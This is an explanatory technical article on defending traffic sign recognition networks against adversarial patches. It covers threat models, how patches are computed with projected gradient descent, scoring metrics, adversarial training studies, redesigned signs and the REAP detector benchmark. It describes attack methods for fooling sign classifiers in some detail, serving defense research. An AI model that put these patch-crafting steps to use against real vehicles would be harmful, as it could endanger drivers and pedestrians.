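# Defenses for traffic sign recognition models against adversarial patches

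## What is a patch attack on a sign reader, and how is a defense scored?

Traffic sign recognition is the automatic reading of road signs from camera images, now done almost entirely by neural networks. An adversarial patch is a printed sticker whose pattern an attacker computes so that the network misreads the object underneath, for example reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) showed that one small printed patch could work in any scene, because the network responds to it so strongly that the rest of the image has little effect. Road signs are easy to attack because anyone can walk up to one. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) also points out that only the camera can read a sign, so a car's laser scanner cannot correct the error.

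### How a network reads a sign

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A 32×32 color image, a common input size in this research, has 1,024 pixels with three numbers each (red, green, blue), or 3,072 numbers in all. A convolutional neural network slides small filters over this grid. Filters in the early layers respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns such as a digit or a red rim. Pooling steps between layers shrink the grid, so a slight shift of the sign makes little difference. The last layer produces one score for each class of sign, and the network's output is the class with the highest score.

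Training adjusts the filters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. An attacker adjusts the patch to raise this loss.

The tests use two kinds of model, classifiers and detectors. A classifier takes an image already cropped to one sign and names the sign. A detector takes a full street scene and returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A patch can make either model misname a sign, and it can also make a detector miss the sign entirely.

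Most classifier tests use one of two datasets. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) presented one of them, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 51,840 cropped photographs in 43 classes, taken from about ten hours of daytime video. Convolutional networks read these images better than the human test subjects did. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute that hosts the data, each physical sign contributes 30 images, taken as the car approached. The 12,630 test images therefore show only about 421 different signs, so a score on them reflects less variety than the image count suggests.

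LISA is a US dataset with 47 types of sign, some of them very rare, so researchers usually keep only the 16 or 17 best represented. Attack tests on it can be small. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, measured resistance to stop-sign stickers on 40 LISA images, so each image changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, trained eight network designs on each dataset and reached 96.1% to 99.4% accuracy on GTSRB and 99.3% to 99.9% on LISA without an attack. A defense that lowers accuracy on clean signs by five points therefore multiplies the number of errors made when there is no attack.

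### What the attacker may change

A threat model states what the attacker can do, and a score for a defense holds only within the threat model of its test. In the patch threat model the attacker chooses a bounded region of the image and gives the pixels inside it any values at all. Every pixel outside the region stays as it was. Let x be the image, y its correct class, f the model and L the loss. The mask M is a grid of the same size as the image, with ones inside the region and zeros elsewhere, and δ is the change that the attacker adds. The attacker's problem is:

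maximize L(f(x + Mδ), y) over δ

Here Mδ is the pixel-by-pixel product of M and δ, and x + Mδ must remain a valid image, with every color value between 0 and 1. If the attacker may also choose the patch's location, the maximization runs over M as well. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimizes the loss toward one particular wrong class.

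A defense's guarantee depends on how many regions M may contain. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) concentrates on one square that can sit anywhere on the image, and assumes that the defender has a cautious estimate of its size. A guarantee for one square does not by itself cover two separate stickers.

An older and larger body of research instead lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. Under an L∞ bound of ε, no color value may change by more than ε. Under an L2 bound, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε. With an L∞ bound of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, all 3,072 color values in a 32×32 image can shift by up to 8, and a person would notice little. A 5×5 pixel patch changes at most 75 of those values but can set each to anything from 0 to 255. Brown and colleagues warned that defenses built for small changes might not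 withstand such large ones.

The same 5×5 patch covers 25 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or 2.4%, and fits into 784 positions. On a stop sign 76 cm wide that fills the frame, five pixels correspond to about 12 cm. Wu and colleagues train against a larger 7×7 patch, which covers 4.8%. Percentages like these mean little without the image size. The GTSRB camera recorded scenes of 1360×1024 pixels, where a square patch covering 2% would be about 167 pixels wide, while the signs in the dataset are 15 to 222 pixels across. For street scenes, *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that renders patches onto photographed signs, therefore gives patch sizes in inches on the sign.

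Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described the best-known example of the threat in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Their classifier for US signs, LISA-CNN, classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car.

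The team got this result by cropping each sign by hand. When they cropped at random, the rate for LISA-CNN fell to 70% on average, although the model still misread the sign 90% of the time. LISA-CNN and its GTSRB counterpart are also markedly more susceptible to attack than general-purpose image networks, according to a 2024 comparison by Pavlitska and colleagues. Yet both remain the usual starting point for tests.

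### How the attacker computes a patch

Nobody can solve the maximization exactly for a realistic network, so attackers search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick. For a patch it runs as follows:

1. Fill the patch with random values.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that raises the loss.
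3. Move each value inside the patch a small step α in that direction.
4. Project: clip any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically for dozens or hundreds of rounds.

In symbols, one round is x_next = Proj(x + α · M · sign(∇L)). Whole-image attacks omit M, and their projection also keeps the total change within ε.

A search for adversarial images can miss the one with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better. Their evidence comes from small L∞ changes to images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, so it applies to patches only by analogy. Even for those small changes, it does not rule out an image with a much higher loss.

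The strength of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge and may only be able to submit images and see the model's answers. White-box attackers are rarer in practice than in papers, but defenders need to know the worst case, which these attackers show.

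An adaptive attack is designed to beat the defense as well as the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require that the attacker design the attack after the defense is final, with no restriction beyond the threat model. Suppose a defense looks for busy, high-contrast regions and paints them grey. An attacker who knows only the classifier will produce a busy patch, which the defense will paint over. An adaptive attacker adds a term to the loss that keeps the patch smooth enough to avoid detection. Designers often test their own defenses with attacks that are too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which had already come with an adaptive test.

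Tests also differ in how many images a single patch must work on. A per-instance patch is computed for one image and has to work only on that image. A per-class patch has to work on every sign of a class, so an attacker could print one design for all stop signs. Hingun and colleagues compute per-class patches from as few as five images per class and test them on signs not used to compute them. They regard the per-class patch as the more realistic threat, and the per-instance patch as an upper limit on what the other attacks can achieve. A defense that scores well against per-class patches may do worse against per-instance ones, so the two scores do not belong in one ranking.

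### How to score a defense

A defended classifier has three accuracy scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that it reads correctly with the defense on. Robust accuracy is the share that it reads correctly under one particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it reads correctly and for which a proof shows that no patch within the stated limits can cause a misreading.

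Clean, robust and certified accuracy can differ widely, as in this hypothetical test on 100 signs. Without a patch, the defended model reads 96 signs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 96%. When testers use PGD to attack each image with a 5×5 patch, the model still reads 81 of those 96 signs correctly, so its robust accuracy over all 100 signs is 81%. A certification procedure then proves that no such patch can make the model misread 52 of the signs, so its certified accuracy is 52%. The other 29 signs withstood PGD but were not certified, so a harmful patch may still exist for them. If a stronger attack later breaks 14 of these, robust accuracy drops to 67%, but it cannot drop below 52% as long as the attacker uses a single 5×5 patch.

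Robust accuracy is thus an optimistic estimate of accuracy under the worst possible attack, and certified accuracy is a pessimistic one. Xiang and colleagues note that robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. This is true for a worst-case attacker, who can always leave the image unchanged, but measured robust accuracy can be higher than clean accuracy. One detector that Hingun and colleagues trained missed fewer signs with patches than without, probably because it had adapted to patches during training.

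Certified recovery, the stronger kind of certificate, guarantees the correct class despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only that a patch either fails or sets off an alarm. An attacker can set off the alarm on purpose, which leaves a driverless car with no reading of the sign.

Papers on attacks usually report an attack success rate instead. Hingun and colleagues take the signs that the model finds without the patch and calculate the share that it misses with the patch. In the invented example that is 15 of 96, or 15.6%. Eykholt and colleagues count only photographs that the model misreads as the class the attacker wanted, and for a right-turn sign they report 73.3%, or 11 of 15. The model misread the other four as other classes, so an untargeted count, which includes every misreading, would have given 100%. Pavlitska and colleagues, who also use a targeted count in their 2024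 paper, caution that a model's accuracy could be zero even when the attack success rate is zero.

Detectors need further metrics because they can miss a sign as well as mislabel it. The false negative rate is the share of all signs that the detector fails to report correctly. Unlike the attack success rate, it includes signs that the detector would have missed without the patch. Hingun and colleagues tested one undefended detector against a 10×10 inch patch and measured a false negative rate of 50.5% and an attack success rate of 39.2%. Most of the gap comes from signs that the detector missed even with no patch in the scene, which made up 20.2% of the total.

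Both rates depend on two thresholds that the tester sets: how confident the detector must be before a box counts, and how closely the box must overlap the true outline of the sign. Mean average precision (mAP) depends on them much less. As the confidence threshold falls, the detector finds more of the signs but also reports more false ones. Average precision summarizes this tradeoff for one class by averaging the share of reports that are correct across all levels of the share of signs found. The mAP is the mean of average precision over classes, and in many versions also over several overlap thresholds. A higher mAP is better. The mAP is harder to picture than a count of missed signs, and Hingun and colleagues report both.

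### Four families of defense

Adversarial training trains the model on patched signs, recomputing the patches against the model as it learns. Certified defenses, such as PatchCleanser, process the image so that a proof of robustness can cover every patch up to a stated size. Other methods search the image for the patch and blank it out or paint over it before the sign is classified. Consistency checks compare the model's prediction with features that a small sticker can hardly alter, such as a stop sign's eight-sided outline, red color and lettering.

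## Does adversarial training make a sign classifier resist stickers?

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on photographs as the camera took them. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each photograph that an attacker could make. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two levels:

minimize over θ: E [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the training images x and their correct classes y. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. Developers approximate the inner problem with PGD. For each batch of images, they run some PGD steps against the current weights, then update the weights on the attacked images. They have to compute new attacks each time because an attack on the old weights may not work on the new ones. One PGD step takes about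 as long as one ordinary training step, so training with seven PGD steps per batch takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training.

The formula leaves open which changes δ the attacker may make, and on road signs the results depend heavily on that choice.

### Training against noise on the whole image

Wu and colleagues first trained models with existing methods for resisting small changes to every pixel, then tested them on stop signs with stickers. They adversarially trained some of these models with an L∞ bound ε of 4 or 8 on the 0–255 scale. Training directly at ε = 16 made no progress, so they also used a curriculum that started at ε = 4 and repeatedly doubled the bound up to 32, each time continuing from the model already obtained. The last doubling reduced accuracy on clean validation signs from 96.95% to 65.63%.

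They also tested randomized smoothing, which changes how the model makes its prediction. The smoothed classifier g outputs

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η is random noise from N(0, σ²I)

The defender makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise of strength σ to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer across the copies. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 copies per image and also trained the classifier on noisy images, since those are what it has to classify in use. The noise is meant to be much larger than the attacker's change, so that the change makes little difference to the answer.

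The researchers placed several small rectangular stickers on 40 LISA stop signs, in the positions that Eykholt and colleagues had used, and let the attacker optimize the colors for up to 1,000 steps. The undefended classifier classified all 40 signs correctly without stickers, but its accuracy fell to 42.5% after ten attack steps and 25% after 1,000. The best noise-trained model, from the curriculum at ε = 16, reached 42.5% after 1,000 steps, and most of the others were at best marginally better than no defense. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 reached 62.5%, but this improvement did not carry over to face recognition. When the same team attacked that task with patterned eyeglass frames, smoothing gave less than 20% accuracy even against fairly weak attacks.

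Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for why the models remained vulnerable to stickers. Whole-image noise might be so hard to defend against that the models had learned no resistance at all, or they might have learned to resist noise but not stickers. To find out, the team attacked the models with the types of noise used in training. Against L∞ changes of up to 8, the curriculum model correctly classified 86.76% of the validation signs, compared with 24.65% for the undefended model. Smoothing was also effective against moderate L2 changes. The training had therefore taught the models to resist noise, but that resistance did not extend to stickers.

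The result supports the warning by Brown and colleagues about defenses built for small changes. The L2 attacks in the test had a maximum size of 3, with color values on a scale from 0 to 1. A 7×7 sticker that shifts each of its 147 color values by 0.5 has an L2 size of about 6.

### Training on the worst rectangle

Wu and colleagues therefore kept the training objective and replaced the attack inside it. In their rectangular occlusion attack, the attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere on the image and fills it with any colors. The thorough way to compute it would be to run PGD at every position and keep the worst result. A 7×7 square that moves in steps of two pixels fits into a 32×32 image at 169 positions. At 30 PGD steps each, that makes 5,070 steps for a single training image. The team saved most of this work by choosing the position before the pattern:

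1. Put a plain mid-grey square on the image and compute the loss.
2. Move the square by two pixels and compute the loss again, until it has been everywhere.
3. Fix the square at the position with the highest loss.
4. Run 30 steps of PGD on the pixels inside it.
5. Update the model's weights on this image, with the correct class as its label.

This exhaustive version needs 169 runs of the network plus the 30 PGD steps. A gradient-guided version needs less computation. It computes the gradient of the loss for the unpatched image and adds up the squared gradients inside every candidate square. It then tries the grey square only at the ten positions with the largest sums, where changes affect the loss most. In both versions, Wu and colleagues fine-tune a normally trained classifier.

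On the same 40 stop signs and under the same 1,000-step attack, exhaustive occlusion training reached 90.5% accuracy and the gradient-guided version reached 84%. Training used a single square, never groups of small stickers, so the resistance carried over to a pattern the model had not trained on. Resistance to whole-image noise improved much less. With L∞ changes of up to 8, the best occlusion-trained models classified 46.86% of the signs correctly, far below the curriculum model.

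Adversarial training reduced validation accuracy on clean signs from 98.69% to 92.51% with the exhaustive search and to 95.82% with the gradient-guided search. On the 1,148 validation images, that means about 86 or 48 errors instead of 15. The model still classified every clean stop sign correctly, so the extra errors are all on other signs, which the sticker test did not include.

How firm are these figures, with only 40 signs in the test? If a model reads 36 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 77% to 96%. That is far above the undefended 25%, but it is too wide to rank the two search methods, which differ by fewer than three signs. (The figure of 90.5% corresponds to 36.2 signs, so it must be an average over several runs, although the paper mentions repeated runs only for smoothing.)

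The two figures are also the best that each search method achieved on these 40 signs. Wu and colleagues trained sixteen variants with different rectangles, search methods and numbers of PGD steps. Their accuracy under the full attack ranged from 71% to 90.5%, and even the worst was more accurate than smoothing. More PGD steps in training did not reliably help. With the exhaustive search and the 7×7 square, 20 steps gave 79% and 7 steps gave 85%. One of the variants that took the least compute to train, with a 10×5 rectangle, gradient-guided search and seven PGD steps, reached 78% and kept clean validation accuracy at 97.53%. A developer who cannot accept losing six points on clean signs might well prefer it.

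### Larger patches

The stop-sign test used one class and fixed sticker positions. Wu and colleagues also tested a square patch of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced, on validation signs from every class except the attacker's target class. The table gives accuracy by patch size.

| Share of image covered | Undefended | Noise curriculum, ε = 16 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | Occlusion training, 7×7 |
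|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.38% | 96.77% | 95.39% | 94.69% |
| 5% | 75.87% | 86.93% | 83.28% | 90.68% |
| 10% | 58.62% | 70.21% | 68.17% | 88.41% |
| 15% | 40.68% | 66.11% | 53.86% | 81.79% |
| 20% | 33.10% | 51.13% | 48.79% | 72.30% |
| 25% | 22.47% | 40.77% | 33.10% | 58.71% |

The square used in training covered about 5% of the image. With a patch twice that area, the occlusion-trained model lost about two more points of accuracy, but at five times the area its accuracy fell to 58.71%. Any sticker that large would cause some of that loss, because a patch over a quarter of the image can hide the symbol that identifies the sign.

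Noise training looks better here than it did on the stop signs. At 5% coverage it is less than four points behind occlusion training, and it is two points ahead on clean signs. This is probably because the attack was easier to resist. The team made one patch from 15 images, aimed it at a single wrong class and pasted it at random positions. A patch made for each image and placed where it does the most damage is a harder test.

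### Moving the patch during training

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, ran that kind of test on GTSRB. A grey-square search can miss the worst position for a computed pattern, so their attack adjusts position and pattern together. It starts with random colors in an 8×8 patch, 6.25% of a 32×32 image, at a random position. In each round it takes one gradient step on the colors. It then tests shifts of two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the one that raises the loss most, if any does. The attack returns the patch from the round with the highest loss.

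Trying all four directions takes four extra runs of the network per round, so a faster version tries only one, chosen at random. During training, the attack runs for 25 rounds, and half of each batch is clean images, to preserve accuracy on them.

Rao and colleagues compared several ways of training a ResNet-20, a 20-layer network. Their baselines were normal training, training on patches with random content, and filtering images before classification. The filter, a sparse Fourier transform, rebuilds the image from a limited number of frequency components and treats a limited number of pixels as corrupted. The researchers attacked every model 33 times per image, with up to 1,000 rounds, and counted an image as an error if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the share of images that each model misread (100% minus its accuracy). Its last two columns are for patches that move during the attack.

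| Defense | No patch | Fixed corner position | Random position | Moving, one direction tried | Moving, four directions tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Training on random-content patches | 2.0% | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Fourier filter, block by block | 2.4% | 11.8% | 74.6% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial training, fixed position | 2.1% | 3.0% | 85.6% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
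| Adversarial training, random position | 2.1% | 3.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial training, moving, one direction | 2.4% | 3.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial training, moving, four directions | 2.7% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Adversarial training with moving patches cut the error under the strongest attack from 98.8% to about 10.5%. Varying the patch position during training is essential, because a model trained on computed patches in one corner did worse against patches elsewhere than a model trained on random colors in random places. Random colors alone are not enough, though, since the attacker still fooled the second model on four signs out of five.

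Trying four directions during training brought no gain over trying one. When the team gave every training method 50 network runs per image, the one-direction version's error stayed at 10.4%, while the four-direction version had only ten rounds of attack and ended at 23.2%. Under the same limit, training with random positions gave 20.0% error, higher than the 16.4% it had reached with half as many attack steps. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance in training.

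Clean accuracy did not suffer in this study. The error on unpatched signs stayed between 2.0% and 2.7%, a spread of about nine images in a test set of 1,273. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so unlike clean ones that learning to read them does not interfere with reading normal signs. Another reason may be that they kept the patch out of the central 10×10 pixels, because covering the center had caused a significant drop in accuracy. Wu and colleagues let their rectangle go anywhere and lost three to six points. If that explains the difference, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy mostly when it includes stickers over the symbol itself. The error of about 10.5% does not cover such stickers, which a real attacker could use.

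An adversarially trained model can also make more errors when the attack runs longer. Rao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. One of their trained models had an error rate of 16.4% when the attack ran for 10 rounds and 57.2% when it ran for 1,000. A test that stops after a few dozen rounds can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. But training against patches computed for single images also protected CIFAR-10 models against a universal patch, one pattern that has to work on every image, and lowered the error rate from 74.8% to 9.1%.

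### The choice of sign and network

All these researchers pasted their patches into image files. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes their scores a lower bound on robustness to real stickers, because a printed sticker must also work from many angles. They are right that this makes the attack harder, but their argument holds only if the optimizer found something close to the worst patch and the tested signs and networks are typical.

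The stop sign is not typical. *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (Bayzidi, Smajic et al., 2022) tested 11 networks on five GTSRB classes, using ordinary stickers without any computed pattern. The stop sign was the hardest of the five to disrupt and the 30 km/h sign the easiest. A stop sign has a unique outline and four letters across its width, while a 30 km/h sign differs from a 20 or 80 sign only in its first digit. On the "children crossing" sign, two or three stickers in the worst places brought accuracy close to zero, although up to five in random places made little difference. A defense that works on stop signs may therefore do considerably worse on speed limit signs, which the 40-sign test did not cover.

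A classifier's resistance to stickers also depends on its network. Wu and colleagues used LISA-CNN, which has only three convolutional layers. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) still tests its attack only on LISA-CNN, on the grounds that it is the most common model for the task. Pavlitska and colleagues computed a separate attack on each of their eight networks and found LISA-CNN the easiest to fool. Two compact general-purpose networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both kinds of attack in that study, one using inconspicuous grey-toned marks and the other more visible ones. Network size does not explain the difference, since the vulnerable GTSRB-CNN has about 16.5 million parameters, nearly five times as many as MobileNetV2.

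They then printed altered stop signs for three of the networks, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera toward them. These are the rates at which each network output the attacker's chosen class:

| Network | Training data | Inconspicuous marks | Visible marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.71% | 4.62% |
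| Network with spatial transformer | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| Network with spatial transformer | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

None of these models had a defense. Training LISA-CNN on the German data instead of the American data lowered the success rate of the inconspicuous attack from 100% to under 2%, a bigger change than any defense achieved in the stop-sign test. Pavlitska and colleagues think the small size of the LISA dataset explains the difference. The rates come from one printed sign per attack and count only misreadings as the target class, so they cannot be used to rank the networks.

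A spatial transformer is a network component that learns to shift, rotate and scale the image before the rest of the network processes it. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that networks with this component held up best against simulated shadows, light patches and obstructions, especially the changes in lighting. The result in the last row of the table is a reason not to rely on spatial transformers against printed patterns.

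The choice of network still appears to matter after adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) applied occlusion training to larger networks and tested them with a stronger attack. The attack places four square stickers one after another at the positions that raise the loss most, then optimizes their colors. Together, the stickers cover about 5% of the image. ResNet-18 classified 67.53% of the attacked signs correctly, MobileNet classified only 45.28% correctly, and a third network, VGG, did not train successfully. MobileNet's low accuracy is surprising because it performed well without a defense, and it means that developers cannot choose a base network from tests on undefended models alone.

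Their attack also gives reason for caution about the earlier 90.5%. Against an occlusion-trained model, the four-sticker attack beat a single optimized square at every sticker size that Shua and colleagues tried. The sticker positions that Wu and colleagues had used worked poorly in these tests, but those positions were meant for stop signs, and Shua and colleagues' dataset contains none. The model had trained on a single rectangle, so four separate stickers go beyond its training, but someone with a printer can easily make four stickers instead of one.

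### Redesigning the signs

Shua and colleagues went on to ask whether a road authority could make the classifier's task easier by changing the signs. Official standards fix the design of every sign, so they treated the standard S as something to optimize along with the model:

minimize over S and θ: E [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The images x now show signs that follow the standard S. The team changed only the pictogram and its color. The outer shape of a sign has to stay the same because drivers know that a triangle means a warning.

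The researchers collected five alternative pictograms per class, such as different drawings of a bicycle. They went through the classes one at a time, trained models with each alternative, and kept the drawing that gave the best accuracy under attack. Colors can vary continuously, so they used gradients to choose them. In each of 400 rounds, they trained the model on a quarter of the data, attacked the signs of one class, and changed the pictogram's color slightly in the direction that lowered the loss on the attacked images.

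This requires new photographs after every change of color, which nobody could take on real roads, so the team generated images from 14 scenes with Austrian highway signs. They inserted the pictograms of seven classes and varied blur, brightness and noise to obtain 22,050 images.

Combining redesigned signs with occlusion training raised ResNet-18's accuracy under the four-sticker attack to 83.86%, from 67.53% with occlusion training on the original signs. MobileNet's accuracy rose from 45.28% to 69.86%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 95.81% to 97.11% for ResNet-18 and from 92.50% to 95.58% for MobileNet. Color contributed more than the drawings. The optimized colors lay near the extremes of the color range, which suggests that the gain comes from making the classes look more different from one another. That difference cannot explain the whole gain, though, because assigning extreme colors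 at random did worse than changing only the drawings.

The results vary between training runs. Shua and colleagues repeated the color search ten times and reported the model that did best on validation data, which may overstate the method's benefit somewhat. But a new model trained from scratch on the finished designs came within 1.66 points of the original result, so the advantage seems to come from the signs rather than from chance in training one model.

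In an online study with 108 participants, people read the redesigned signs about as accurately as the standard ones (93% versus 94% on average, not a statistically significant difference). Participants saw a legend beforehand, and the team leaves readability for color-blind people to future work. The team says the method is not ready for use because it covers only seven of at least 43 classes. Even a complete set of designs would protect only the signs that an authority had replaced.

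### Training studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have looked for ways to train sign classifiers without computing patches. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) train on GTSRB images with two blank squares over random parts of the sign. This training is mainly meant to prepare the classifier for a certified defense, but they also tested the classifier without that defense, attacking it with a patch that covered 2.4% of the image and was computed for each image at a random position. Training on blanked-out images lowered accuracy under attack from 76.1% to 70.0% for a small five-layer network, but raised it from 76.6% to 80.7% for the much larger ResNet-50. They trained each model only once, so the difference between the networks may partly reflect chance. Training on computed patches has a much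 larger effect than either change, which is consistent with Rao and colleagues' poor result with random colors.

The undefended models in this study classified about three quarters of the patched signs correctly. In the GTSRB test by Rao and colleagues, an undefended model classified fewer than 5% correctly with patches at random positions. Their patch covered more than twice as large a share of the image, and the attacker had 33 attempts per image instead of one. Robust accuracies from different studies are therefore weak evidence of which defense is better.

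MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, use written descriptions of the signs. A language model's text encoder turns sentences such as "white sign, red border, number 50" into lists of numbers. During training, an extra loss term pulls the classifier's internal features for an image toward the description of the correct class. Another term uses the similarity between class names to soften the labels, so that the model does not treat all wrong classes as equally wrong. The total loss is

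L = L_CE + λ · L_align + μ · L_proto

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy, L_align is the description term and L_proto is the class-name term. The weights λ = μ = 1 worked best overall. After training, the developer discards the text part, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

Adversarial training raised accuracy against computed stickers by 1.9 to 5.1 points on GTSRB and by 2.1 to 7.9 points on LISA, across four networks. Accuracy on clean signs improved in seven of eight cases. The gains against stickers were consistent but small, and the networks still classified only 46% to 69% of the stickered signs correctly.

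The attack was also easier to resist than a white-box one, because MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed the stickers against two fixed older networks and then tested the new models on them. They leave attacks on the new models themselves to future work. They also excluded adversarial training by comparing only methods that train on clean images, so the study does not show whether training with descriptions could replace training with patches or improve it.

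Randomized smoothing was one of their baselines and did worse than in the test by Wu and colleagues. Under stickers, it changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 3.5, and it reduced one network's clean accuracy on LISA by 71.8 points. A likely explanation is that they added noise only at prediction time, to a classifier that had not trained on noisy images.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also tested printed stickers by fixing two paper bars to a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographing it from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 m. Four networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases after normal training and in 12 of 16 after description-based training. The 16 cases cover only four distances and one sticker design, and a car needs to read a speed limit from much farther away than five meters.

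Training on one kind of attack may also leave a classifier vulnerable to others. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that models trained on one of four types of projected-light patch had noticeably lower average accuracy across all four types than a defense that repairs the image. Newer work on training against computed patches, such as *PBCAT* (2025), deals mainly with object detectors.

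## Does adversarial training hold for detectors in real street scenes?

A car's camera delivers whole street scenes, so in practice adversarial training has to work on detectors too. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give the three terms that typically make up a detector's loss:

L = L_cls + L_loc + L_obj

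The term L_cls is large when the predicted class is wrong, L_loc when the box is in the wrong place, and L_obj when the detector wrongly predicts whether a box contains an object. An attacker can raise any of these terms, so a detector can fail in more ways than a classifier.

The main evidence on road signs comes from REAP, the benchmark by Hingun and colleagues. It contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes from around the world. The benchmark has two versions, which give quite different numbers. Detectors distinguish the 100 most common sign classes in the main version, while in the simpler one, REAP-S, they sort signs into 11 groups by shape and size, such as octagon or small diamond.

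### Fitting a patch to a photographed sign

Earlier digital tests often pasted a flat, bright square onto the image. REAP instead renders the patch as it would look on that particular sign:

1. Take the outline of the sign from the Vistas annotations and fit a polygon or an ellipse to it.
2. Mark four reference points, such as four corners of an octagon or the ends of an ellipse's axes.
3. Compute the perspective transformation that moves these points from a front view of the sign to their places in the photograph, and apply it to the patch. (A triangle has only three corners, which allow a simpler transformation.)
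4. Match the patch's brightness and contrast to the sign's.
5. Blend the patch into the photograph.

For step 4, a patch P becomes αP + β. The value β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the difference between the 80th and the 20th percentile. Suppose those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black areas of the patch then become dark grey (0.2), white areas become 0.6, and the patch keeps only 40% of its contrast. The complete rendering is

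X′ = t(M) · t(αP + β) + (1 − t(M)) · X

where X is the photograph, M the patch's mask and t the perspective transformation. Every operation is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient of the detector's loss back through the rendering to the patch.

To check how realistic their rendered patches were, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. They rendered the same patches onto the photographs of the bare signs and compared these images with the photographs of the printed patches. The rendered colors differed from the real ones by 0.11 on average (root mean square). The perspective transformation placed the patch corners more accurately than shifting and scaling did.

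Lighting mattered much more than angle. A 10×10 inch patch reduced the mAP of the undefended YOLOF detector to 47.4 on the 11-class version. Without the lighting step, a patch of the same size reduced it to 30.6. Replacing the perspective transformation with shifting and scaling changed mAP by less than two points.

The scale of the patches is less certain because a photograph does not show how large a sign is. The team assigned each group of signs the size that US guidelines specify for expressways. At that size, a stop sign is 36 inches wide, and a 10×10 inch patch covers about 9% of it. The same patch would cover about 21% of a 24-inch stop sign, which is another standard size. The benchmark therefore probably understates the effect of a patch of a given size on smaller signs.

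### How the detectors were trained

Hingun and colleagues tested three detector designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, while YOLOF does both in one pass. DINO uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of the image to one another. They trained each detector twice, once normally and once adversarially, on a separate Mapillary collection of traffic signs.

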